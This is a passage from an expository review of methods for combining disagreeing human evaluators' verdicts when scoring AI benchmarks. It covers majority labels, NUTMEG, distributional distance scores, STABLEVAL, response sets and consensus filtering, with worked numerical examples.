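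This is sensible if there is a true label to find. But the model cannot represent two standards, so it can treat a different standard as inaccuracy. Suppose ten perfectly consistent evaluators judge 100 replies. Eight of them accept 60 and reject 40. The other two reject the same 40 plus 20 more, because they want every reply to mention professional help. The 20 contested replies start with an 80% probability of being acceptable, and each round of estimation moves that probability closer to 100%. The final tables show eight evaluators who never make a mistake and two who wrongly reject a third of all acceptable replies.

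Repeating the exercise does not help the two dissenters, since they would reject the same replies again. They agree with each other more often than independent errors would explain, which is also the clue in cultural consensus theory, but the basic model does not test for it. The agreement shows only that the two have something in common, which could be a principled standard or reliance on the same outdated textbook.

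### A separate answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the single true label for each item with one for each subpopulation of evaluators. In its model, an evaluator either gives her own group's label or "spams", which means she picks a verdict by some habit of her own, such as usually accepting. Her competence is the probability that she is not spamming. The model estimates the groups' labels and everyone's competence together, so an evaluator can side with her group against the overall majority without lowering her estimated competence.

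In the example with groups A and B, NUTMEG would ideally label the reply acceptable for group A and unacceptable for group B. The mix of people on the panel would no longer determine the answer, but a company that sends everyone the same reply would still have to choose between the two labels.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five annotations each. They varied how often the two groups truly disagreed and how often annotators spammed. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three other models became less accurate about the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model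 that assumes one truth per item.

The simulation closely followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, since each group had exactly one opinion on each item and annotators departed from it at random. The results are good evidence that the method works under those conditions, but real groups are rarely so uniform.

Small groups caused difficulties even in the simulation. With five annotations per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items would have no annotation from the minority. NUTMEG can fill such gaps from other items. If it knows only that group A accepted a reply, it uses group B's judgements of other replies that group A accepted. The result reflects group B's general habits and contains no information about how B would judge this particular reply. In a second simulation, five annotations per item were enough for 92% accuracy about a group that made up 30% of the annotators, but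 a group of 10% required more than 15. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when true disagreement was very rare, so a builder could mistake noise for a difference between groups.

The researchers then used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that includes the annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers on labels from different methods and tested how well the classifiers predicted the spread of verdicts among new annotators in each group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority labels, MACE's labels or the separate annotations. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues think the groups did not differ systematically in their offensiveness ratings. They read through the texts and found that most were highly subjective. For example, some annotators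 might call an encouraging remark offensive because it contains vulgar language.

NUTMEG treats a persistent minority within a group much as the older models treat all dissenters. Twelve of the 80 people in group A reject the reply every time, and the model would attribute their verdicts to spamming. If 70% of each group accepted the reply, as in the earlier case of stable differences between individuals, both groups would get the label "acceptable" and the model would attribute all 30 dissenters' verdicts to spamming. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could group annotators by their voting patterns instead of their demographics, which might put such dissenters in the same group, but they did not test this.

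### A rule that can choose the minority's answer

If most people share a mistake, weighting their votes by past accuracy may not be enough to correct it. Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that can find the right answer from a single question, even if only a minority knows it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning that more people gave it than the group predicted on average.

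A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that is the state's best-known city. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes and predict on average that 80% of people will say yes. The other 35 know the right answer and know that many people get it wrong, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5% for yes and 23.5% for no. The actual share for no is 35%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule selects no.

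The reasoning behind the rule is that more people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital than if it were not. People who do not know whether it is the capital should predict a share of yes answers somewhere between those two levels. If it is not the capital, the actual share is the lower of the two, so it falls short of the prediction. The argument assumes that people know roughly how others would answer in each case and base their predictions on this knowledge.

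The rule could help with a factual item if three doctors out of ten notice a dangerous drug interaction and expect their colleagues to miss it. It is much less useful if the informed minority does not realise that its knowledge is unusual. It can also select a false answer if people underestimate how many others believe it. For example, if everyone predicts that one person in 100 will say the Earth is flat and four do, the rule selects "flat" because it is surprisingly popular.

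The "surprisingly popular" rule, which selects the answer that gets more votes than evaluators predicted, should not decide items on which people disagree about what is acceptable. Suppose 70 of 100 evaluators accept a reply and predict 90% acceptance, while the 30 who reject it are used to being in a minority and predict 60%. The average prediction is 81% acceptance and the actual figure is 70%, so the rule selects "not acceptable". But the evaluators have only shown that they underestimated the amount of dissent. If the minority were more inclined to assume that others shared their view, the average prediction could fall below 70% and the rule would select "acceptable", even though nobody's opinion of the reply had changed.

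### How labels compare with people's answers

Some benchmark labels do not match the answer that most people would give. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people judge 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. Each benchmark recorded one correct answer per item. Participants rated the answers on sliders from 0 to 100 and then rated their confidence. The researchers collected 2,685 responses, about ten per item.

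On average across the benchmarks, 69.7% of the responses matched the recorded label. The figure was 88% for simple ethical questions, 72% for moral permissibility and 45% for social support, a task about whether a remark is supportive. The paper describes 45% as below chance, which is doubtful because it uses 50% as the chance level. The researchers sorted the ratings for that task into three categories, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

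If every item split people 70 to 30 and every label recorded the majority's answer, individual responses would match the labels 70% of the time. The average of 69.7% therefore does not mean that 30% of the labels are wrong.

Individual items are better evidence of bad labels. One item in the social support task is the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark labels it unsupportive, but most participants rated it as supportive, with an average of 69. A majority label from this small sample would have represented people's views better than the published label.

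Even a correct majority label leaves out information, as other items show. One item was a reply to the words "Life is good" that suggested the listener try getting one. Some participants were confident that the reply was ironic, and others were confident that it was not. On many items, people were sure of ratings near the middle. Someone who rates a remark at 55 may be certain that it is mildly supportive. If a benchmark divides the scale at 50, that rating and a rating of 45 get opposite labels, although the two people hardly disagree.

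Ying and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of human-like thinking should compare models with the spread of people's answers. They do not extend this to tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human errors would be pointless.

Majority labels also contributed to doubtful claims that models had surpassed people. Bowman and Dahl (2021) wrote *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* when models had matched or beaten human scores on the most popular language benchmarks. One of their examples of legitimate disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. A person answers according to what she means by "sandwich", while a model can learn from the benchmark's training examples which answer annotators usually give.

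Suppose half of a benchmark's items split people 70 to 30 and nobody disagrees about the rest. A typical person will match the majority label on 85% of the items, while a model that always predicts the majority will score 100%. The model is better at predicting the majority, which the person was not trying to do. Bowman and Dahl suggested that this effect could explain part of the reported superhuman performance. They were writing about an earlier generation of models, so their argument is weak evidence about what current systems can do. The comparison is still unfair wherever researchers score a model and individual people against majority labels.

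### The case for majority labels

When 70% of evaluators accept a chatbot's reply to a grieving father, somebody still has to decide whether the chatbot sends it. If the benchmark builder does not combine the verdicts, the people who use the benchmark will have to, and they may know less about how the evaluators reached their verdicts.

Majority voting is also easy to understand and check. Anyone with the verdicts can recalculate the label by hand, and a dissenter can see why her side lost. The Dawid–Skene model requires assuming that evaluators make errors independently, and NUTMEG requires someone to divide the evaluators into groups. A builder's choices here could favor the labels she prefers, even if she doesn't intend them to.

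There is a more formal argument for majority rule in collective choices. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of vote in an option's favour break a tie. Equal treatment of the options is not always desirable, though. If passing a dangerous reply is much worse than blocking a harmless one, the builder could require 80% acceptance instead of a bare majority. The rule would be just as clear, and the builder would have stated openly how she weighs the two kinds of mistake.

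Many items are uncontested, and a majority label loses very little on them. If 95% of a population would accept a reply, a majority of a random panel of three will accept it more than 99% of the time.

Collecting more verdicts per item also costs more. Bowman and Dahl estimated that even a simple language item takes an annotator at least 45 seconds, and that a dataset of 500,000 items with ten annotations each would cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour. At the same speed and pay, three verdicts on each of 1,000 items would cost about $560, and 50 verdicts on each would cost about $9,400. Most builders could afford either. But if the evaluators were psychiatrists who needed five minutes per item and charged $200 an hour, three verdicts on each would cost $50,000, and 50 would cost over $800,000.

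A builder who can pay for only 3,000 verdicts could collect three on each of 1,000 items or 50 on each of 60. The 1,000 items cover far more situations, and occasional wrong labels don't necessarily change which of two graders scores higher. Suppose one grader is right on 90% of the items and another on 80%, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Their expected scores are 86% and 77%, so the better grader still scores higher. But this reasoning holds only if the label errors are unrelated to the graders. A grader that consistently applies the minority's standard would lose points on most contested items, and adding more items of the same kind would not correct the bias.

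## Scoring against the whole spread of verdicts

A benchmark builder can also keep every verdict and let the disagreement affect the score. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### Two systems and three rules

Suppose 100 evaluators judge 100 outputs from each of two chatbots, X and Y. Seventy evaluators accept each of X's outputs. All 100 evaluators accept 60 of Y's outputs, but only 40 evaluators accept each of the other 40 outputs. With majority labels, X scores 100 and Y scores 60.

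*Mean acceptance* averages the shares of evaluators who accept each output. If aᵢ is the share who accept output i, and there are n outputs, then

mean acceptance = (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ) / n

X scores 70, while Y scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. A stricter builder might count only outputs that at least 90% of evaluators accept.

| Rule | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accepts | 100 | 60 |
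| Mean acceptance | 70 | 76 |
| At least 90% accept | 0 | 60 |

The rules differ in how much each rejection lowers an output's score. Under mean acceptance, every rejection lowers it by the same amount. Under majority scoring, the first 49 rejections have no effect, but a few more reduce the score to zero. X gets 3,000 rejections in total and Y only 2,400, but X is never rejected by a majority on any output. The 90% rule allows only ten rejections per output, so X fails on every one.

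All six scores follow correctly from the same 20,000 verdicts, so more arithmetic cannot show which charge is right. The builder has to consider what the outputs are for. If they are safety leaflets that go to everyone, and a rejection means the reader found one confusing, she has a good reason to require 90%. If users can easily ask for another reply, mean acceptance probably describes their experience better. If a group has agreed to settle each reply by a vote, majority scoring measures how often the system would win.

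### Scores for each population

It also matters who rejects the outputs, because the same mean acceptance of 70% can arise in different ways. If the same 30 people out of 100 reject everything X produces, X is useless to them, but the other 70 accept every output. If different people reject each output, everyone accepts about 70% of X's outputs.

A builder who suspects that the dissenters belong to a particular population can calculate mean acceptance separately for each population g, using only that population's verdicts, and then rank systems by the lowest result:

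score for population g = (a₁g + a₂g + ... + aₙg) / n

lowest population score = the smallest of these scores

Judging a system by its lowest score in any population rewards a developer only for improving the system for the population it serves worst. If X's 30 constant dissenters are one population, and they also reject all 40 of Y's disputed outputs, X's lowest score is 0 and Y's is 60.

Averaging each group's acceptance rate over all outputs first can hide its objections to one kind of output. In the earlier example of blunt medical answers and dark jokes, each group accepts 80% of the outputs overall but only 70% of the kind it dislikes. The lowest population score is therefore 80%. If the builder instead takes the lower acceptance rate for each kind of output and then averages the two, she gets 70%.

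Small groups make the lowest score unreliable. Suppose 70% of each of five populations would accept a reply, and the builder recruits ten evaluators from each. The lowest of the five observed shares will average about 53%, because by chance at least one group will usually look stricter than its population is. Averaging over more replies will not remove this bias if she takes the lowest share for each reply.

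The usual remedy is partial pooling, which assumes that evaluators resemble one another to some degree and so pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a review of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, reports that partial pooling is common and that it balanced flexibility and reliability best in an earlier comparison. But if a small group really does reject more replies than everyone else, pooling hides part of the difference that the builder wanted to find.

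Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring an individual's verdicts from group identity. Demographic groups often differ in their judgements of toxicity, but demographics do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks. If a persistent minority were spread evenly across the recorded groups, every group would have the same score.

### Predicting how people will divide

Acceptance scores grade the system that produced the outputs. A *distance* score instead grades a model's prediction of how people will divide over an item. Let pₖ be the predicted share of evaluators who give verdict k, and qₖ the observed share. The Manhattan distance is

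|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + ...

If 70% of evaluators accept a reply and a model predicts 90%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A model that predicts unanimous acceptance is 0.6 away, even though it matches the majority label. Only a prediction of 70% has a distance of 0.

On a rating scale, the size of a mistake matters too. If everyone gives a reply a 4, predictions that everyone will give it a 5 or a 1 have the same Manhattan distance. The Wasserstein distance counts how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the observed ones, which is one point for the 5 and three points for the 1. On a scale with equal steps, its formula is

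|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + ...

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the predicted and observed shares of ratings at or below k.

The organisers of the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition, used both distances (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, which penalises a model more when it assigns a lower probability to the verdicts people gave. The organisers replaced it because Rizzi and colleagues (2024) had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For instance, a perfect prediction of a 70 to 30 split gets a penalty of 0.61, while a model that predicts only 60% agreement on a unanimous item gets a smaller penalty of 0.51.

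Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the spread of verdicts on each item, and another was to predict each annotator's answer. The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always predicted the most common answer or spread from the training data. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Spread: best | Spread: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
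|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The distances for irony mean that the best system misjudged the share of annotators who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. This is better than it sounds, because each item had only about five annotators. If 30% of a large population would call a reply ironic, the share in a random panel of five differs from 30% by about 17 points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the population's split would have a substantial error.

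Individuals were hard to predict on the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. The best system got 28.9% of their verdicts wrong, and the baseline got 31.6% wrong. Across all four datasets, only four teams ranked above the baseline on this task. Gains were large on the last two datasets, but prediction was easier there because the same four people annotated nearly everything and wrote explanations that the leading systems used.

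An annotator's past verdicts were often more useful than demographic details. Opt-ICL, which ranked first overall on both tasks, improved greatly when given examples of an annotator's earlier answers, but hardly at all when given the annotator's demographics. Another team's smaller model benefited from nationality and ethnicity. The top three systems all predicted individual verdicts first, then added them up to get the spread.

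Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the systems would predict new people's verdicts, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A builder would need to know this before using a model, instead of a survey, to estimate how a population would divide.

### Error and prejudice in the spread

The observed spread also contains mistakes, and a distance score rewards a model for predicting them. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If all of this inconsistency came from random slips on yes/no questions, each verdict would have about a 15% chance of being a slip. To get the best score, a model would then have to predict about 15% dissent on items where nobody, on reflection, dissented.

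Researchers can look for mistakes before they calculate the spread. For the sentence-inference dataset, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. The shared task used only the first-round labels, so it may have rewarded some predictions of verdicts that the annotators later judged invalid.

Rechecking verdicts will not remove prejudice, because a prejudiced evaluator can be careful and perfectly consistent. According to Xu and Jurgens, several studies link annotators' racial and political attitudes to how they judge toxicity, including in African American English. If 30% of annotators call a harmless message toxic because of its dialect, a model must also predict 30% to get a distance of 0.

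Defenders of the spread point out that majority labels can do more damage by hiding the views of marginalised groups. If 60% of annotators shared the prejudice, the majority label would be "toxic" and the benchmark would not show that 40% disagreed. This is a good reason to keep the individual verdicts, but the spread does not show which side is prejudiced. Xu and Jurgens find that fairness evaluations in this field mostly describe differences between groups without specifying which are acceptable.

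### Partial credit and stable rankings

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, try to discount unreliable evaluators without forcing a single label on each output. Their method estimates evaluators' error rates much as the Dawid–Skene model does. Where Dawid–Skene is normally used to pick the likeliest label, STABLEVAL keeps the probability of each quality level and turns it into partial credit:

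credit = (probability of level 1 × points for level 1) + (probability of level 2 × points for level 2) + ...

A system's score is its average credit. In the earlier example, where two lenient evaluators outvoted a stricter one, the reply had only a 19% probability of being acceptable. It would get 1 point under the majority label, 0 under the most likely label, and 0.19 under STABLEVAL.

The aim is a ranking of systems that changes little when different people evaluate them. To measure this, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly draw a subset of the evaluators and compare the resulting ranking with the full panel's, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, tau is 14/15 − 1/15, or about 0.87. Stability is the average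 tau over the subsets.

STABLEVAL helped most on MT-Bench, a dataset in which 65 people compared replies from six models and were unanimous about only 16.6% of them. When the researchers varied the evaluators, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.197 places with STABLEVAL, 0.223 with Dawid–Skene and 0.259 with majority voting. The improvement was small, and with all the evaluators included, STABLEVAL and majority voting ranked the six models identically. On a medical dataset with only two evaluators and 39 summaries, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority voting (0.587 against 0.503).

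The paper also claims that partial credit consistently had smaller errors than majority voting in simulations, but its figures include exceptions. With three labels per item, a common number in practice, the mean squared error was 0.0057 for partial credit and 0.0048 for majority voting.

Partial credit expresses uncertainty about one underlying level of quality, not the share of people who accept an output. In the earlier example, where two of ten evaluators consistently dissent, STABLEVAL would give the contested replies almost full credit, as majority voting does. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models can obscure genuine minority perspectives and that a stable ranking is not necessarily fair.

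### When more than one verdict is reasonable

These scores all start from the verdicts people gave, but a verdict can leave out part of what an evaluator thinks. An evaluator's *response set* contains every verdict she regards as reasonable for an item. If she considers both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" reasonable, she has to drop one of them on a form that allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct.

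Three very different panels of 100 people can produce the same 70 acceptances and 30 rejections.

| | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Only "not acceptable" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Panel 2 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Panel 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Of the people who find both verdicts reasonable, 50% in panel 2 and 70% in panel 3 choose "acceptable" when they have to pick one. The share of people who would consider a rejection reasonable is 30% in panel 1, 60% in panel 2 and 100% in panel 3.

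Guerdan and colleagues express the problem as an equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of evaluators who hold each response set when they answer carefully, and E gives the chances that they report a different set by mistake. F gives the chances that they choose each verdict from the set they have in mind. Researchers who make evaluators choose one verdict observe only O, the final split. Different combinations of θ and F can produce the same O, so researchers can't work out the response sets without more information about how people choose.

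A score based on response sets gives credit for any verdict that evaluators consider reasonable. If vᵢ is a model judge's verdict on item i, and rᵢ(vᵢ) is the share of evaluators whose response sets include that verdict, then

response-set score = (r₁(v₁) + r₂(v₂) + ... + rₙ(vₙ)) / n

For panel 2, "acceptable" earns full credit and "not acceptable" earns 0.6. For panel 3, both verdicts earn full credit, so the item cannot distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

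Forced-choice labels can lead a builder to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 replies have only one reasonable verdict. For the other 40, all evaluators find both verdicts reasonable but choose "acceptable" when forced to pick one. Judge J is right about all 60 clear replies and rejects the other 40. Judge K is wrong about ten clear replies and accepts the other 40. J matches 60 of the forced-choice labels and K matches 90, so the builder would pick K. But K gave ten unreasonable verdicts and J gave none, so J's response-set score is 100 and K's is 90.

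In their first experiment, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models judge the toxicity of online comments. The judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31%. Both figures are the largest losses in their versions, so the typical loss may be much smaller. The comparison also treats response sets as the standard, so it will not persuade a builder who only wants to know which verdict people would choose.

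The difference can affect what a content filter blocks. A company that blocks any reply at least half of evaluators consider unacceptable would allow this one if it counted panel 2's forced choices, since only 30 people rejected it. It would block the reply if it counted everyone who finds a rejection reasonable, since 60 people do.

Builders can avoid the ambiguity by asking evaluators to tick every reasonable verdict. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling evaluators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, much as Dranseika added "both" to the question about the ships. Existing evaluations usually record only forced choices, so builders would often have to collect new verdicts.

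### Demanding a match only where people agree

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba's mapping company Amap, judges how human-like a chatbot's conversation is. Its model judge must match people on items where they agree. Where people disagree, its verdict only has to fall within the range of reasonable human opinion. The researchers object that matching the whole spread of verdicts treats both kinds of item alike and rules out reasonable verdicts that nobody on the panel happened to give.

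Three experts rated 712 replies as 0 (fatally flawed), 1 (poor) or 2 (good), and all three agreed on 364 of them, or 51.1%. The experts disagreed partly about how much a reply should say. An evaluator looking for emotional support might find a short reply cold, while one who values personal boundaries might find it suitably restrained.

Language models wrote the judge's rubric from 50 example conversations on which the experts' ratings were unanimous, and revised it when the judge's scores differed from the experts'. The researchers then tested the judge on 355 pairs of replies from the items the experts agreed on. It correctly identified the better reply or a tie 78% of the time, while the best two of nine alternatives scored 58%. Much of this advantage came from ties. On pairs where the experts preferred one reply, with half credit for calling a tie, the judge scored 87% and the closest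 alternative scored 85%.

The evidence for the tolerant half of the rule is much thinner, because Lin and colleagues support it with only two example replies. The experts gave one reply a 0, a 1 and a 2, so no score could fall outside their range. Even when two experts give the same score and the third gives a neighbouring one, the range includes two of the three possible scores. A judge that picked scores at random would therefore score within the range on at least two thirds of the divided items.

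All three experts rated the other reply as passing or good, but the model judge flagged it for giving a diagnosis and discouraging the user from seeing a doctor. This looks like a serious fault that the experts missed or did not mention. It is hard to say whether the objection obeys the rule, because it could fall outside the range of scores people actually gave, and it would fall within the range of all reasonable opinions only if somebody judged it reasonable.

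The agreed items are not entirely reliable either, because a panel of three can easily be unanimous about an item that divides the wider population. A larger panel would probably disagree about some of the 364 replies for which the rule requires an exact match.

### Agreement without an answer key

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, measured common sense without deciding in advance which answers were right. They asked 2,046 people and 35 language models about 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. Each person judged 50 statements, and about 23 people judged each statement.

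A respondent's *consensus* score is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the human majority. Their *awareness* score is the share on which they correctly predict that majority. The overall score is

√(consensus × awareness)

Someone who disagrees with the majority on 30% of the statements but always predicts the majority's view correctly scores √(0.7 × 1), or about 84%. Asking both questions lets the researchers distinguish a dissenter who understands other people's views from someone who misjudges them. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with the statement about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

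The score still depends on the majority, even though nobody wrote an answer key. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with the statement about showing up, so if two of them had changed their minds, the opposite answer would have earned credit. A dissenter can never get a perfect score, however good her reasons are.

On this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. The models ranged from GPT-5 to much older and smaller systems, so the count is weak evidence about current models. People may also have had an advantage because the majority came from human answers alone, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the results held under an alternative calculation designed to address this.

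They also treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave "yes" a 90% probability, they counted this as 90% of the population answering yes. They then scored how widely each statement was accepted as common sense in the human and simulated populations. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.43, compared with 0.60 between human samples. So a model that does fairly well as a single respondent can still be a poor substitute for a survey of how people's answers divide.

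### Predicting a spread and producing an acceptable output

Predicting people's verdicts perfectly would not make an output acceptable. A chatbot could correctly predict that 30% of grieving users would find a reply hurtful, get a distance score of 0, and still send the reply. Matching people's own behaviour has a similar problem, because a chatbot that dismissed grieving users as often as people do would be realistic but still unkind.

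Guerdan and colleagues can answer that prediction and decision are separate steps. A judge estimates what share of people would object to a reply, and the company blocks the reply if that share exceeds a cutoff that the researchers describe as a matter of policy. Lin and colleagues do not ask their judge to reproduce the spread of verdicts on divided items. They score a reply 0 if the judge detects a fatal fault, such as a safety breach, whatever the reply's other qualities.

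Both answers are reasonable, but the builder still has to choose a cutoff for blocking replies, and she can't use a distance score to choose it because the prediction is equally accurate whatever the cutoff. If the company blocks replies that more than 25% of users would find hurtful, the grieving user never sees this one, but if the cutoff is 50%, the chatbot sends it.

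## Limiting the claim to what the verdicts support

A benchmark builder who can't justify one way of scoring contested items can claim less. She can limit the claim to items on which evaluators broadly agree, or say whose verdicts she collected. She can choose to rank systems only when every defensible scoring rule gives the same order. She can also report what evaluators said without claiming that they were right. The table shows how each restriction would change the wording of a claim.

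| Restriction on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items | "95% of the chatbot's replies are acceptable." | "Evaluators broadly agreed on 60 of the 100 replies and accepted 57 of those. They were divided on the other 40." |
| Population | "People find the replies acceptable." | "On average, 85% of a random sample of British adults accepted each reply." |
| Comparison | "System Y is better than system X." | "At least 90% of evaluators accept more of Y's outputs than X's, but a majority accepts more of X's." |
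| Subject | "This reply to a grieving user is acceptable." | "Seventy of 100 evaluators judged this reply acceptable." |

### Sixty agreed items and forty contested ones

Suppose a builder collects verdicts on 100 replies from a chatbot. At least 90% of the evaluators give the same verdict on 60 of the replies, accepting 57 and rejecting three. The other 40 are contested. The verdicts support the claim that 95% of the uncontested replies passed.

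A score for all 100 replies depends on how the builder counts the 40 contested ones. If a reply fails whenever a substantial minority objects, all 40 fail and the score is 57%. If a reply passes whenever a substantial minority accepts it, all 40 pass and the score is 97%. Majority labels give a score in between, such as 87% if the majority accepts 30 of the 40.

A range of 40 points is still informative because it shows how much of the score depends on how dissent is counted. Suppose a second chatbot passes on 90 of 95 agreed items, with five more contested. Its score on agreed items also rounds to 95%, but its range is 90% to 95%. Readers who saw only the two 95% scores would not learn that people disagree about the first chatbot's replies eight times as often.

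The range of 57% to 97% reflects disagreement among evaluators and is not a margin of error. The exact 95% confidence interval for 57 passes out of 60 is about 86% to 99%. Ten times as many replies of the same kind would narrow this interval to about four points wide, but 40% of the replies would still be contested and the range would stay the same.

Clearer questions can narrow the range. Suppose evaluators disagree about 25 of the 40 disputed replies only because some evaluators require an explicit reminder that the user is talking to a machine. The builder can then score the replies separately under each standard. The range is 82% to 97% if the reminder is optional and 57% to 72% if it is required.

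The score on agreed items is also misleading on its own because it rises when rejected replies become disputed. If the developer changed the three rejected replies so that half the evaluators accepted them, the chatbot would pass on 57 of 57 agreed items. The lower end of the range would still be 57%, since the number of replies that nearly everyone accepts would not change.

Real medical data produce a narrower range than this example. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of all judgements were "met", meaning that the reply met the criterion. If every case had exactly two graders, as 94.1% did, both would have said "met" in about 66% of cases and "not met" in about 12%. The pass rate would then be about 85% on agreed cases and between 66% and 88% overall, depending on how the contested cases are counted.

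### Benchmarks that keep only agreed items

Some dataset builders remove contested items before testing any system. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether models can predict common moral judgements. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For most categories, five people relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. For character traits, all three annotators had to agree. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

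The four-out-of-five rule can treat an act as a clear case even when a large minority of people would disagree. If 70% of a population would call an act wrong and 30% would not, there is about a 56% chance that at least four of five random annotators would give the same answer and the act would enter the dataset as a clear case.

Recent benchmarks use similar rules. *OmniVCBench* (2026) tests models on cell biology, *UrduMMLU* (2026) on exam questions in Urdu, and *FREA* (2026) on whether chemical reactions are feasible.

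| Items | Rule for keeping an item | Items judged | Left out because of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology questions | All three annotators approve it | 7,923 | 543 (7%) |
| Urdu exam questions | Annotators choose the same answer | 17,565 | 1,611 (9%) |
| Chemical reactions | Two annotators agree, at once or after joint review | 759 | 49 (6%) |

The two chemistry annotators initially disagreed on 168 reactions, or 22%. They settled 119 of these by reviewing them together against a written guideline, which left 49 unresolved. Deleting every initial disagreement would have removed more than three times as many items as deleting only those 49. Joint review is less reassuring for questions of taste or values, where one person may just give in to the other.

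Removing questions that annotators disagree on also does little harm to an exam benchmark, because an exam question should have one right answer and disagreement suggests a mistake or a badly written question. When annotators have to interpret behaviour, the same rule can remove most of the data. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, keeps majority labels. On one of its tasks, the three annotators split two to one on 9,170 of 14,000 questions, so a unanimity rule would have left only 4,830.

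In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built a Japanese dataset modeled on ETHICS. Three or four people checked each label, and the researchers dropped items that split the checkers, keeping 77,896. In the part that asks which of two situations brings more well-being, kappa was only 0.18. Takeshita and Rzepka argue that this does not compromise the dataset because they excluded the items with significant disagreement. But when agreement is that close to chance, a small panel will also agree by accident on many items that would divide a larger one.

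A benchmark with "consensus" in its name may still contain contested items. In HealthBench's consensus dataset, physicians agreed on tags for each user's message, such as whether it lacked necessary information. Physicians still disagreed about whether the reply met the criteria in about 19% of the 8,526 cases from this dataset that Borgohain and Mariathas examined.

### Whether filtering removes the hardest cases

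An item that evaluators agree on can still be hard for a system to get right. Hendrycks and colleagues made a harder test set from ETHICS by selecting examples that two small language models tended to get wrong. The best model they tested averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test set but only 47.9% on the hard one, even though annotators had agreed on the items in both. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

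The HealthBench analysis gives a better idea of what filtering removes. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad replies and split on borderline ones. Some of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. A weaker version remained after they corrected for that. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's message was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as with no uncertainty.

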